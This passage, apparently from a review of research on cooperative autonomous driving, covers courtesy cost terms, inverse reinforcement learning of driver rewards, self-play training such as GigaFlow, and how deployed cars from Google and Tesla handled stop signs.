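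Schwarting and colleagues also found that merging drivers were more competitive than the others. The difference is statistically clear, but merging drivers have to change lanes before their own lane ends. If the learned reward doesn't fully account for that, their urgency will look like competitiveness.

### Charging a car for inconvenience

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, had approached cooperation from the designer's side. Cars that plan around other drivers' reactions had begun to cut people off or inch forward at intersections, because they could predict that the human would give way. Sun and colleagues added a courtesy term to the car's cost:

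cost = own cost + λ × max(0, human's cost − human's cost in a comparison case)

The car's objective penalizes making the human worse off than in the comparison case but doesn't reward making the human better off. This is the main difference from SVO, where a car with an angle above 0° also gains by helping. Sun and colleagues based the asymmetry on the psychological finding that people weigh losses more heavily than gains.

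Suppose an autonomous car gains 3 points by cutting in, and the human behind loses 1 point by braking. The inconvenience is 1 compared with an undisturbed drive, so the car cuts in only if λ is below 3. In the simulations, a larger λ made the car leave more room when it merged ahead of the human. When the human drove faster, the courteous car merged behind instead.

The comparison case matters as much as λ. Sun and colleagues considered three cases: the autonomous car is absent, it does everything it can to help the human, or it carries on as it was. In one simulation, a human wants to turn right as the car approaches from the left. In the first two cases, the human could have turned at once, so a courteous car slows down and waits. In the third, the human would have had to slow down anyway, so an equally courteous car goes first. The designer's choice of comparison therefore determines which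 car goes first, and the formula gives no basis for deciding which comparison is fair.

Later courtesy terms use different comparisons. *Socially Compatible Control Design of Automated Vehicle in Mixed Traffic* (2021) penalises the squared difference between the human's speed and the speed limit. If the limit is 30 m/s and a human follows the autonomous car at 25 m/s, the penalty is 5² = 25 at every step, even if the human is happy at that speed. Under Sun and colleagues' third comparison, the penalty would be zero if the autonomous car had been driving at 25 m/s all along. The term in *Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data* (2020) depends on how much the autonomous car's presence changes the other driver's likely behaviour, whether or not the change makes that driver worse off.

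### Are human drivers courteous?

Sun and colleagues also asked whether people drive as if they had a courtesy term. They used IRL to fit two cost functions, with and without courtesy, to 100 recorded lane changes on Interstate 80 in California, and tested both on another 53. They point out that an extra feature will nearly always improve the fit to the training data, so the results on the other 53 are better evidence. On those, the cost function with courtesy produced paths that were closer to the human ones and left more room for the driver behind.

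Adding the courtesy term also changed the other weights in the cost function. With the weight on reaching the target lane fixed at 1 in both versions, the weight on keeping up speed fell from 20,800 to 196, and the weight on a smooth ride rose from 580 to 67,000. How much these drivers seemed to value speed therefore depended on whether the model included courtesy. This is a problem for the view that a program can learn the arrival term first and add cooperation later.

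The better predictions don't establish that the drivers were being polite, because a driver who only wanted to avoid being hit from behind would leave the same gap. The only other feature that measured distance to other cars was exp(−distance), which falls below 0.0001 at 10 metres if the distances are in metres. At ordinary following distances, the courtesy term may therefore have been the only part of the model that depended on the driver behind.

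Sun and colleagues say λ is difficult to set. They also doubt that designers should estimate it from demonstrations, because people may not want a car that is exactly as courteous as the average driver.

### A learned reward for cars that plan together

Kurzer, Bitzer and Zöllner (2022), in *Learning Reward Models for Cooperative Trajectory Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether IRL could replace hand-tuning the reward of a planner that already coordinates several cars. The planner itself generated the demonstrations, 50 for each of six scenarios involving lane changes, merges and approaching traffic. The reward had seven features, including desired speed, desired lane, acceleration and collisions, and the weights were the same for every car. The researchers tried both a weighted sum and a small neural network as the reward function.

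The learned rewards produced about as few collisions as the hand-tuned baseline, which had taken many days to adjust. Cars reached their desired speed 46 percentage points more often and their desired lane 5 points less often. With the neural network, their paths were also closer to the demonstrations in all six scenarios. The weighted sum did worst in the scenario where a car changes lanes because another car has to merge into its lane, with a collision rate 5 points above the baseline's.

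IRL can evidently save a good deal of tuning, at least when the demonstrators are programs. But apart from collisions, every feature describes a car's own lane, speed or motion, and none measures whether another car makes progress. The cooperation comes from the planner, which accounts for how the cars interact, so we can't tell from the weights how much one driver should give up for another.

### Kind, cautious or expecting to be hit

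Drivers may brake for a merging car to avoid a crash rather than out of kindness. Suppose that in the example, A might force its way in even if B holds its speed, and that each driver would lose 10 points in the resulting crash. A selfish B would then lose 1 point by braking and, on average, 10 times the probability of a crash by holding its speed. The table compares four drivers.

| Driver B | Angle | B's cost of a crash | Chance B gives to A forcing its way in | B's choice |
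|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary selfish | 0° | 10 | 5% | Hold speed |
| Kind | 45° | 10 | 5% | Brake |
| Cautious | 0° | 30 | 5% | Brake |
| Expecting to be hit | 0° | 10 | 20% | Brake |

If an analyst assumes that every driver has the ordinary crash cost and the ordinary expectation, the analyst can explain the last two drivers' braking only by assigning them an angle above about 8.5°. They would then appear to care about A, although neither does. A local habit of letting one car in at a time could also produce this braking, as a right-of-way rule can at a stop sign.

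To separate these drivers, an observer needs situations in which kindness, caution and expectation lead to different actions:

- If A has already stopped at the end of the ramp and clearly won't pull out, B has little to fear. A kind driver may still open a gap, while the other two have much less reason to.
- If more cars are waiting behind A, a kind driver has more reason to brake, but the risk of a crash with A is about the same.
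- A cautious driver should also keep a long distance from parked lorries and roadworks, where nobody benefits from the extra room.
- A driver who expects to be hit should brake when A speeds up towards the gap, and stop braking when A gives up. A kind driver would keep the gap open.

Drivers and pedestrians can also show care for others by speeding up. In one of Muench and colleagues' simulations, a car waits while a pedestrian uses a zebra crossing. A pedestrian who values the car's progress walks faster to clear the road sooner, whereas one who is only cautious would have no reason to hurry for the driver's sake. Similarly, a highway driver can help a merging car by speeding up to open a gap behind, or by moving over a lane.

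Recordings contain some of these situations, but an analyst would usually need to see the same driver in several of them. Cameras over a highway typically show each driver for a few seconds and at most one merge.

### Testing a driver model on German highways

Both SVO and courtesy also depend on a model of what each driver wants for themselves. In *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021) tested such a model on real traffic. They copied it from an interaction-aware controller that Sadigh and co-authors had published in 2018. The controller predicts how a human driver will respond to each of its possible actions and chooses the action that works out best for the car. Researchers had tested the controller with people in a simulation seen from above, but had not checked its driver model against recorded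 traffic.

The recordings came from highD, a collection of drone footage of German highways. Siebinga and colleagues extracted all 5,581 single lane changes to the left. They left out changes to the right because German drivers must keep right when that lane is free, and the model's reward has no term for this rule. The reward has four terms: keeping a desired speed, staying in the centre of a lane, staying on the road, and keeping a distance from other vehicles.

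For each lane change, they fitted a separate set of weights and put a simulated driver with those weights in the same starting position. They also gave the simulated driver the future movements of all the vehicles around it. The model only had to reproduce the manoeuvre it had learned from, so these conditions were very favourable.

The fitting failed for 2,302 lane changes, apparently mostly because the program was moving toward rewarding drivers for departing from their desired speed. Every human had changed lanes safely, but the simulated drivers for the other 3,279 lane changes behaved as follows.

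| What the simulated driver did | Share |
|---|---|
| Changed lane, like the human | 40.2% |
| Collided | 26.7% |
| Stayed in lane and followed the car ahead | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 15.0% |

If failed fits count as misses, the model reproduced only 24 per cent of the lane changes. Even when it chose the right manoeuvre, it left a smaller safety margin than people do. At the speeds they were travelling when they changed lanes, human drivers would have hit the vehicle ahead in about 5 seconds on average, compared with about 2 seconds for the simulated drivers.

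Many of the collisions happened because the penalty for being near another vehicle depends only on distance and ignores whether one vehicle is catching up with the other. The penalized area has a fixed shape, long and narrow. Careful drivers often moved into gaps inside it, because a car close behind is no threat if it isn't catching up. The program could fit this behavior only by learning a small collision weight, as if the drivers hardly minded being near other cars. With so little penalty for getting close, the simulated driver stayed in its lane and hit the slower vehicle ahead.

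### What defenders of the model can answer

The most serious objection is that the simulated drivers planned only 0.2 seconds ahead, or about 6 metres at the average speed. Siebinga and colleagues took the number of planning steps, five, from the original controller, and the length of each step, a twenty-fifth of a second, from the recordings. Even the hardest braking that the model allowed would reduce the speed by only 1.3 m/s in 0.2 seconds. Someone who moves into a slow left lane to overtake a lorry gains nothing for several seconds, so the model could not explain the move with any choice of weights. Siebinga and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave longer horizons to future work.

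Defenders of IRL can also say that a single lane change is too little data to estimate four weights. Siebinga and colleagues doubt that more data would help much, because they think the problem lies in the features, and they recommend measuring time to collision instead of distance. If they are right, the result is evidence against one reward function rather than against IRL. DriveIRL, described earlier, included time to collision and drove well in Las Vegas, though it also had a handwritten safety filter.

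A third answer is that a controller doesn't need a perfect model. It observes the human again at every moment and revises its plan, while the simulated drivers had to complete the whole recording on their own, so small mistakes could build up. Siebinga and colleagues didn't connect the model to a controller, so they can't say which errors would matter. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) presents a framework and a case study for evaluating the controllers themselves. Still, a controller that wrongly predicts that a quarter of drivers will crash is likely to either drive too cautiously or be unprepared for what drivers actually do.

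The test did not cover the model of Schwarting and colleagues, whose reward may be better, but it shows why a smaller average error is weak evidence that a model has learned drivers' objectives. A predicted path that clips a car in the next lane may be only a metre from the path the human took, so its error would be small even though it predicts a crash.

### One reward for calm and aggressive drivers

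Researchers often pool recordings of many drivers and fit one reward to all of them, rather than a separate reward or angle to each. Suppose half of the drivers on a highway brake for a merging car nine times in ten, and the other half do so one time in ten. Overall they brake half the time, so a noisily rational model with a single reward assigns equal reward to braking and holding speed. The first group actually prefers braking by 2.2 points, and the second prefers holding speed by the same amount. At every merge, a car with the pooled reward would choose between the two at random with equal probability, which none of the drivers do.

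Real drivers differ in this way. When Huang, Wu and Lv learned a separate reward function for each of 100 highway drivers, they predicted the drivers' positions more accurately than with one shared by all of them. Other methods group the recordings into a few driving styles and learn a reward function for each style.

Koev (2026), in *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, proposes to learn a single reward from mixed drivers but let the designer choose its style. The work extends IQ-Learn, the method behind MAMQL, whose training includes a penalty that pulls the learned reward towards zero. Koev adds a penalty that pulls it towards a target instead:

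average of [learned reward − λ × (cos(α) × own reward + sin(α) × social reward)]²

The vehicle's own reward covers progress, speed and collisions. Its social reward gives points for slowing down near a junction while other vehicles approach and takes points away for making them brake. The designer sets the target angle α, and λ determines how strongly this target influences the result.

Koev tested the method in highway-env, the simulator that Haynam and colleagues used. Three simulated experts, trained at angles of 0°, 45° and 90°, each supplied a third of the demonstrations. The table gives the outcomes for a single car crossing an intersection in traffic.

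| Driver | Collided | Arrived | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert at 0° | 29% | 70% | 1% |
| Expert at 45° | 25% | 54% | 21% |
| Expert at 90° | 29% | 0% | 71% |
| Learned from the mixture, no target | 18% | 24% | 58% |
| Learned from the mixture, target 0° | 29% | 55% | 16% |
| Learned from the mixture, target 45° | 23% | 46% | 32% |
| Learned from the mixture, target 90° | 11% | 1% | 88% |

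Without a target, the learned car arrived in 24 per cent of trips, compared with an average of 41 per cent for the experts it learned from. It stood still for about half the time, compared with about a third for the experts, so it did not simply average their behaviour. With a target of 0° or 45°, the same demonstrations produced clearly different and more decisive driving. The 45° car's collision rate was two percentage points below its expert's. Koev sees this as evidence that the car also learned skills from the other experts, but the difference is within the variation between runs.

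The method lets the designer choose a car's driving style and lets other people inspect that choice. But it doesn't learn from the demonstrations how considerate a car should be, because Koev wrote the social reward by hand and the designer picks the angle. Setting these by hand is risky. At a target of 90°, the most altruistic setting, cars hardly ever crossed the junction because the social reward rewards a car for waiting nearby while others approach. This resembles the cars trained on Roach's reward that stayed put at green lights. All the demonstrators were simulated, with known angles, and Koev did not test demonstrations from drivers who deliberately obstruct others.

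Giving more weight to other drivers did not always reduce collisions. The expert whose objective counted only its effect on others crashed as often as the one whose objective counted only itself, and the expert at 45° crashed only slightly less often. Among the cars that learned from the mixture with a target, collisions fell from 29 to 23 to 11 per cent as the angle rose. But arrivals fell too, and the car with the fewest collisions almost never reached its destination.

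## Driving learned by self-play, without inferring a reward from people

A program may not need to know how much people care about one another to give way to them. Crashes are bad for everyone involved, so a program that practises among other drivers could learn to give way from a reward for arriving without a crash. In self-play, copies of one driving program share a simulated road and learn from each other's behaviour. Each copy collects its own reward, and a copy that forces its way into a junction risks a crash if the other car does the same. If this is enough, engineers can skip inverse reinforcement learning.

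Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, make the best case for this view. They built a simulator called GigaFlow and trained one neural network to control every road user in it, without recordings of human driving.

### The GigaFlow reward

The reward has nine terms. The table shows the ones that matter most here.

| Event | Points | How the value varies between drivers |
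|---|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint or the final goal | +1 | The driver must come within 2 to 12 m |
| Collision | −(a + 0.1 × speed in m/s) | a is between 0 and 3 |
| Leaving the road | −b | b is between 0 and 3 |
| Crossing a stop line at a red light | −c | c is between 0 and 1 |
| Harsh acceleration or jerk | −d for each limit exceeded | d is between 0 and 0.1 |
| Moving forwards above 2.5 m/s | +0.0025 per second | Fixed |

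The other terms concern lane position, direction of travel, reversing and time. No term mentions giving way, taking turns or keeping a distance.

At the start of each drive, the simulator draws new weights for every driver. The network receives its own driver's weights as an input, so it learns a range of driving styles, including drivers who run red lights and a few who will drive against traffic. It also receives other vehicles' positions, sizes and speeds, but not their weights or destinations.

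Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also made some drivers erratic. Up to 5 per cent occasionally can't see other vehicles, and up to 10 per cent brake sharply at random. The network doesn't learn from these drivers' experience, but the other drivers have to share the road with them. They wanted to train a defensive driver whose safety doesn't depend on others' cooperation. A car that follows too closely will eventually hit one that brakes at random, so it has a reason to keep its distance even though the reward has no term for following distance.

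### Why a car would wait

A GigaFlow driver with one goal left would lose little by waiting three seconds for a crossing car. The discount factor of 0.999 per 0.3-second step would reduce the goal's value of 1 by about 0.01, and the driver would give up at most 0.0075 in speed bonus. A crash at 10 m/s would lose the driver 2.5 points if its collision weight is 1.5, so going first is worthwhile only if the chance of a crash is below about 0.7 per cent. That limit is about 1.8 per cent for a collision weight of 0 and 0.4 per cent for a weight of 3.

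In the stop-line example at the beginning, the discount factor was 0.9 per second and the limit was 8 per cent. At this speed, even GigaFlow's most reckless drivers have good reason to wait, largely because they lose so little by waiting.

When two cars meet, one of them still has to go first. In the two-car game, a car scores 1 point for going alone, 0 for waiting and −10 for a crash. If two copies of the same network could not tell their situations apart, each would settle at going one time in 11, and both would wait in 83 per cent of encounters. But at a real junction, both cars can nearly always see some difference between them, such as which is closer. A single network can learn to go when its car is closer and wait when it is not, so two cars running the same program act differently, and the average reward per car rises from 0 to 0.5.

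Such a rule can develop from small differences in how often cars brake. Early in training, cars crash a lot, and the network learns to brake when another car is near. If it brakes slightly more often when its car is the one further from the junction, the closer car can go a little more safely. The closer car then goes more often, which gives the further car more reason to brake.

The designers also switched off the time penalty for stationary cars, which they say makes drivers more willing to wait. By their own figures, though, this spares a driver only 0.00025 points during a ten-second wait, while discounting lowers the value of each goal still ahead by 0.033. They probably encouraged waiting more by limiting red lights to ten seconds in training, so that a driver penalized for running a red light never gains by doing so. Both measures encourage waiting in general, without specifying when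 a car should let another driver go first.

### Results on the road with copies and formulas

A full training run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving. It takes less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors and costs less than $8,000, or under $5 per million km. The roads come from eight synthetic maps, which the simulator stretches, shears and mirrors.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the network at several stages of training on a highway where an accident blocks all lanes but one. After a billion steps of experience, the cars avoided collisions but couldn't merge across several lanes. Every car got through reliably only after 100 billion steps. This is consistent with the idea that deciding who goes first is harder than avoiding collisions, but merging across a highway also demands more of every other driving skill.

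The finished network beat the best earlier programs on several driving benchmarks without training on any of them.

| Benchmark | GigaFlow | Best earlier program | How the other vehicles move |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, Longest6 (score) | 92 | 83 | Handwritten rules |
| nuPlan, Val14 (score) | 93.8 | 92.2 | Intelligent Driver Model, along the lane centre |
| Waymax (scenes with a collision) | 0.43% | 4.59% | Intelligent Driver Model, along recorded paths |

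Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested their car in Waymax, a simulator for scenes recorded by Waymo's cars. It had 187 collisions in about 44,000 scenes, and they consider it at fault in five. Most of the others happened because a simulated vehicle swerved into the car or because the scene began with a collision.

These are impressive results for a program that has never seen a person drive, but the last column shows why they are limited evidence about cooperation. In nuPlan and Waymax, the scenes came from recordings of human driving, but a car-following formula set the other vehicles' speeds. CARLA's scenarios and traffic rules are handwritten. The benchmarks therefore don't test whether a self-play driver and a person can agree on who goes first.

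The network also does not closely reproduce the recorded drivers' behaviour. In Waymax it averaged 5.9 metres from the human's position, against 2.3 metres for a program trained by imitation, and over all the scenes it drove 7 per cent further than the humans. On a separate test of realism it scored 0.62, better than several programs trained on human data but below the leading ones.

In the longest test, 50 copies of the network, all with the highest collision weight, drove together and travelled about 3 million km between incidents. American drivers average roughly 829,000 km per police-reported crash. The comparison favors the network because each copy met only careful drivers who had learned in the same way.

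The result does answer one worry about hand-written rewards, that cars will crash as often as the reward makes worthwhile. With a collision weight of 3, a crash at 10 m/s subtracts 4 points and a completed trip with no waypoints adds 1. If a parked car scores 0, a car that crashes once for every four completed trips breaks even with it. As with CaRL, the trained cars crashed far less often than the break-even rate of their reward.

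### Driving among strangers

A tougher test is to put a self-play driver among cars that behave differently from its training partners. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*. They trained their own networks in PufferDrive, a fast open simulator, rather than testing GigaFlow, which is closed-source. Training ran for 100 billion steps, a tenth of GigaFlow's total.

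They compared a simple reward, with terms only for reaching the goal, colliding and leaving the road, and a complex one. The complex reward adds most of GigaFlow's other terms, such as comfort and lane position, and raises the fixed part of the collision penalty from 0.5 to 3. Neither reward varies between drivers. They tested on 1,000 busy scenes from Waymo's recordings and counted only collisions that the tested car caused.

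Trained with the simple reward, the car caused almost no collisions when driving among copies of itself. Among vehicles driven by the Intelligent Driver Model, its collision rate was about ten times higher, and further training brought no steady improvement. The complex reward, which had a heavier crash penalty and more detailed rules about good driving, produced the same pattern with an even larger gap.

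The researchers also scored each drive from 0 to 100. The score is zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or misses its goal, and otherwise depends on comfort and lane position. The table compares the car trained with the simple reward with PDM, a rule-based planner that has no training partners to adapt to.

| Other vehicles | Self-play car | Rule-based planner |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the self-play car | 59.5 | 29.1 |
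| Trained with varied weights, aggressive setting | 58.4 | 34.0 |
| Trained with varied weights, cautious setting | 44.3 | 16.5 |
| Trained to imitate people | 48.5 | 30.4 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 46.7 | 24.0 |
| Replayed human recordings | 38.8 | 20.6 |

Unfamiliar partners explain only part of the self-play car's decline. The rule-based planner also did worse among replayed recordings, which can't react to anyone, and among very cautious cars, which tend to block the road. Imitation-trained traffic is a better test of the effect of unfamiliarity because it reacts to other cars and resembles people. In that traffic, the self-play car's score was 19 per cent lower than among its own copies, while the rule-based planner's was 5 per cent higher. The self-play car had evidently adapted to partners like itself. It still scored much better than the planner with every kind of partner, so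 most of what it learned carried over.

Distelzweig and colleagues consider GigaFlow's varied reward weights an effective but demanding answer to the problem. The method needs enormous amounts of practice, and engineers must choose a range of rewards instead of tuning a single one. The variation also has to include the differences that matter between road users. According to *SHRED* (2026), all of GigaFlow's road users share the same vehicle dynamics and way of choosing destinations, so a GigaFlow pedestrian is in effect a very small, agile car. *SHRED* trains cars, pedestrians and cyclists together, with separate rewards and ways of moving for each.

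Sisask used GigaFlow's method on a map of Tartu, Estonia, aiming eventually to drive there. In specially constructed tests, the cars got through intersections without colliding. But they ignored stop signs, exploited the reward at traffic-light stop lines, and relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. Self-play can be expected to produce this last fault, since a car trained only among cars that brake for it learns little about handling one that won't.

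The tests by Distelzweig and colleagues included no stop signs or traffic lights, so they say little about formal rules of priority.

### A convention that people do not share

Self-play can also go wrong when every car drives carefully. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) notes that most of self-play's successes have come in variants of zero-sum games, whereas driving is probably general-sum. In a two-player zero-sum game such as chess, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player at least the value of the game against any opponent, so training a policy against copies of itself is a reasonable way to prepare it for unfamiliar opponents. At a stop sign, however, an equilibrium strategy is safe only if the other driver follows the same equilibrium.

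Suppose the copies have learned that the car on the left goes first. Under the rewards from the two-car game, each gets 1 when it is on the left and 0 when it is on the right, an average of 0.5. Then one of the self-play cars meets a Californian who gives priority to the right. When the self-play car is on the left, both go and it gets −10. When it is on the right, both wait and it gets 0. Its average falls to −5, although it drives just as before and its reward function is no worse than the Californian's.

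Training alone can't correct this, because the right-first and left-first conventions earn the copies the same reward. GigaFlow's mirrored maps make the two even more alike. In real encounters, unlike in this game, drivers watch each other approach and can change their minds, so a mismatch would more often cause hesitation than a crash. But they can adjust safely only if each recognizes what the other is doing, and *SPACeR* (2025) names divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads.

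An engineer could write California's rule into the reward to settle ties between two cars. But the rule wouldn't cover the many cases where drivers rely on local habit, and the obvious way to learn those habits is from people.

### Keeping self-play close to human driving

In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) start with a network trained to imitate drivers in one city, then let it practise by self-play on a map of another. The reward is simple, with 1 for reaching the goal and −0.75 each for a collision and for leaving the road. The method also uses the new city's speed limits and traffic density, but no driving recordings from that city.

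The program maximizes

expected reward − λ × KL(imitation policy ‖ new policy)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy's choices are from those of the imitated drivers. Suppose those drivers would wait in 80 per cent of encounters of a certain kind. A new policy that waits half the time incurs a divergence of 0.19, while one that waits only 1 per cent of the time incurs 3.2. The penalty therefore tolerates moderate changes but makes it expensive to give up something people usually do. The researchers choose its strength, λ.

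In the main test, the network learned to imitate Boston drivers and was then tested in scenes from Singapore, where traffic keeps left. It reached its goal in 42 per cent of the Singapore scenes before self-play and in over 90 per cent afterwards. Its realism, measured against recordings of Singapore drivers not used in its training, rose from 0.679 to about 0.765.

As the title says, the method needs no human demonstrations from the new city, but it still depends on demonstrations from the old one. Wang and colleagues say that without these demonstrations, such a minimal reward could produce cars that reach their goals but don't drive like people. The cars learned what differs between the cities, such as the side of the road and the shape of the junctions, from self-play and the map, and they learned manners from Boston's drivers. The improvement in realism suggests that many of these manners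 transfer well, though an average over speeds, distances and road positions doesn't show whether the cars learned who goes first in Singapore.

Other researchers use human data in a similar way. According to *SPACeR*, an earlier method called Human-Regularized PPO adds a small amount of demonstration data to self-play. *SPACeR* itself uses a large model of human driving to reward human-like behaviour. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) also combines self-play with human data.

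*TerraZero* (2026) objects that a penalty for departing from recorded behaviour ties the car to what the recordings contain, so it can't freely discover anything better. This is a fair concern about emergencies, which recordings rarely include and in which the usual human response may be poor. The concern is weaker for ordinary turn-taking, because a car doesn't benefit from following a better convention if nobody else follows it.

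### Imitation first, written penalties second

Developers can also choose the training method by how common a situation is. Recordings contain plenty of ordinary driving for a program to imitate but few dangerous situations, so a written reward can guide learning in those. Waymo researchers argued for this combination of imitation and reinforcement learning in *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022).

The approach has since become common. Yang and colleagues call the refinement after imitation "post-training", and it often includes a penalty for moving too far from the imitated policy.

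In one common form of post-training, the network proposes several trajectories for the same scene, a rule scores them, and the network becomes more likely to choose those that scored above the group's average. This works well for collisions, because a trajectory that hits a car scores much lower than one that doesn't. But if all the proposals get similar scores, the network learns almost nothing. Suppose the car yields early and smoothly in one proposal, and late enough to make the other driver hesitate in another. If the rule counts only collisions, progress and comfort, the two may get the same score, and the network won't learn to prefer the first.

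The network can also improve only by choosing manoeuvres that it proposes. Yang and colleagues note that networks trained by imitation tend to stay close to the demonstrations, so developers have to add data on dangerous situations and recoveries or make the networks try different manoeuvres. Even then, a network may raise its total score by exploiting the easiest component of the reward.

Some developers therefore collect more information from people. Some methods learn from the moments when a safety driver took over. In preference learning, a person or another model compares two trajectories for the same scene, and the network learns to favour the better one. A comparison can show that one yield was better timed than another without anyone having to define good timing. This approach still depends on people's judgement about cooperation, so it reduces the need to write a cooperative objective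 but doesn't remove it.

Self-play can also provide the examples for imitation. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) uses a GigaFlow driver, which receives exact positions, to teach a network that drives from camera images. The student drives, and the teacher shows what it would have done in each situation the student reaches. On one benchmark, students that learned this way in traffic with other learners scored 14.6 points higher than students that only copied fixed examples. In one scene, the self-play student slowed behind a braking car and then steered round it. Plain imitation failed there, which the study attributes to a shortage of training examples from just before a stop.

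PlusAI (2026), which develops self-driving trucks, describes a similar combination in its own system. The company trains its program by self-play "anchored in real miles", and a separate layer checks each proposed trajectory for collisions. As with DriveIRL's filter in Las Vegas, avoiding the most obvious dangers doesn't depend only on what the program has learned.

### Rewards that lead to an equilibrium

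When several drivers learn at once, their behaviour may never settle, because each keeps adjusting to the others. Yan and Liu (2026), in *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, look for rewards that prevent this. In a Markov potential game, there is a single function Φ of everyone's behaviour such that, whenever one driver changes policy,

change in that driver's return = change in Φ

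In that case, drivers who each improve their own return are all increasing the same function. Under some technical conditions, a standard learning method reaches a Nash equilibrium.

Yan and Liu give conditions under which a driving reward should have this property. Terms for a driver's own speed, comfort or energy use can take any form and can differ between drivers. Terms that involve two cars must be symmetric, so if one driver loses 3 points for a near miss, the other also loses 3. In this respect, arriving is easier to specify than avoiding collisions, because the designer can choose each car's arrival term without considering the other cars' terms.

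The two-car game fits these conditions. If each driver gets 1 point for going and both lose 11 when both go, then Φ is 0 if nobody goes, 1 if one car goes and −9 if both do. When both are about to go, either driver can gain 10 points by waiting, which also raises Φ by 10. But Φ is the same whether the left or the right car goes first, so learning will reach one of the two equilibria, and nothing in the reward determines which. A penalty only for the car that takes the other's turn would favour one equilibrium, but it isn't symmetric, so the guarantee would no longer apply.

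A more serious limitation is that the proof assumes the other cars' paths stay the same when one car changes its behaviour. This holds for cars that follow fixed plans, but Yan and Liu's trained network takes account of the distance and speed of the cars in front and behind, as any car that gives way must. The guarantee therefore doesn't clearly cover the drivers they trained.

The experiments are still encouraging. One car merges from a ramp into a lane with eight others. The reward encourages a speed of 15 m/s, gentle acceleration, long times to collision and well-separated arrivals at the merge point. In 500 simulated tests, the merging car had no collisions and always merged, whether the other cars used the same network or followed the Intelligent Driver Model. A car trained alone among vehicles following that model crashed more often overall. Training alongside other learning cars seems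 to have helped, which is some evidence against the idea that self-play always produces narrow habits. However, part of the safety was built in, because the cars in the main lane could only choose actions that kept them at least three seconds from a collision.

### Where the cooperation came from

These systems differ in how much engineers wrote down, how much came from people and how much the cars learned from each other.

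| System | Written by engineers | Learned from people | Learned from interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cusumano-Towner and colleagues | Reward terms, ranges of weights, erratic drivers, light timings | Nothing | Gaps, merging, order at junctions |
| Wang and colleagues | Three reward terms, strength of the anchor | Boston drivers' habits | Driving on Singapore's roads |
| Imitation with post-training | Scores for safety, progress and comfort | Ordinary driving, sometimes preferences | Recovery from mistakes, if training includes it |
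| Yan and Liu | Speed, comfort and spacing terms, a limit on unsafe actions | Nothing | Timing of the merge |

GigaFlow shows that cars can learn to cooperate with one another without a reward term for cooperation. This is strong evidence against the view that a car can't learn to give way unless a cooperative objective is first recovered from people. But by choosing the other drivers in the simulation, engineers still partly specified how a car should treat other people. If they had left out the drivers that brake at random, the cars would have had less reason to keep their distance. If every other driver had been careful, the cars might have learned to expect others to brake. The results with unfamiliar partners suggest that this choice is easy to get wrong.

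Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also suggest adjusting the weights of a trained network until it drives like a well-chosen human. This is inverse reinforcement learning, and it would probably have the same trouble as before. They ran the network through nuPlan scenes with 200 random sets of weights and looked for the settings that best explained the differences between the resulting paths. The collision weight was not among the top six, which were a preference for one side of the lane, the precision required at a goal, and the weights on lane centring, comfort, alignment with the lane and speed against the traffic.

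## Deployed cars at stop signs and school buses

Companies with self-driving cars on public roads have had to decide what the cars should do when the traffic code differs from how people usually drive. They rarely publish their training objectives, so outsiders can't audit a reward function as Knox and colleagues did. But companies must explain safety recalls to the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and some of these explanations describe the trade-off that the driving software got wrong.

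### A Google car at a four-way stop

In a 2009 test, one of Google's cars could not get through a four-way stop because it kept waiting for the other drivers to stop completely and let it go, while they kept inching forward to gain an advantage. Richtel and Dougherty (2015) reported the incident in *Google's Driverless Cars Run into Problem*, a New York Times article that Rear View Safety reproduces. Google was still programming its cars to follow the letter of the law in 2015.

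Google's program treated a complete stop as the sign that another driver was giving way. The human drivers showed their intentions by moving, as Manitoba's handbook advises. Either custom works if everyone follows it, but here the other drivers kept creeping forward without stopping completely, so the car kept waiting. Giving more weight to arriving quickly would not have solved the problem by itself, because the car also needed to interpret the creeping and respond to it.

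By 2015, Google was making its cars drive more like people, including by creeping at stop signs and pausing less often (Fortune, 2015). Chris Urmson, who led the project, said the prototypes were "a little more cautious than they need to be". Human drivers had hit Google's cars from behind in 12 of 16 minor accidents. Fortune suggested that overcautious driving might be responsible, but the count can't show that without a comparison with how often people rear-end each other. *Here's What Happens When Google's Self-Driving Car Drives Too Slow* (Korosec, 2015) reports that a motorcycle officer pulled over one of the cars in Mountain View, California, in November 2015.

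In MPR News' *Driverless cars not smart enough to handle dumb humans* (2015), John Lee, a driver safety expert at the University of Wisconsin, says people often resolve unclear encounters by making eye contact. A driverless car can't make eye contact, so creeping forward is one of the few ways it can signal.

### Tesla's programmed rolling stop

Tesla programmed a common human habit, the "rolling stop", into its software. In October 2020, it released the function to a limited group of drivers who were testing Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, a system that steers, brakes and accelerates under the driver's supervision. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla submitted, a car could travel through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) without stopping.

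The car rolled through a stop sign only if the driver had enabled the function and every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less. The car also needed good visibility and had to detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists near the intersection. If any condition failed, it came to a complete stop. Engineers programmed the rolling stop, so the car did not learn it from recorded drivers.

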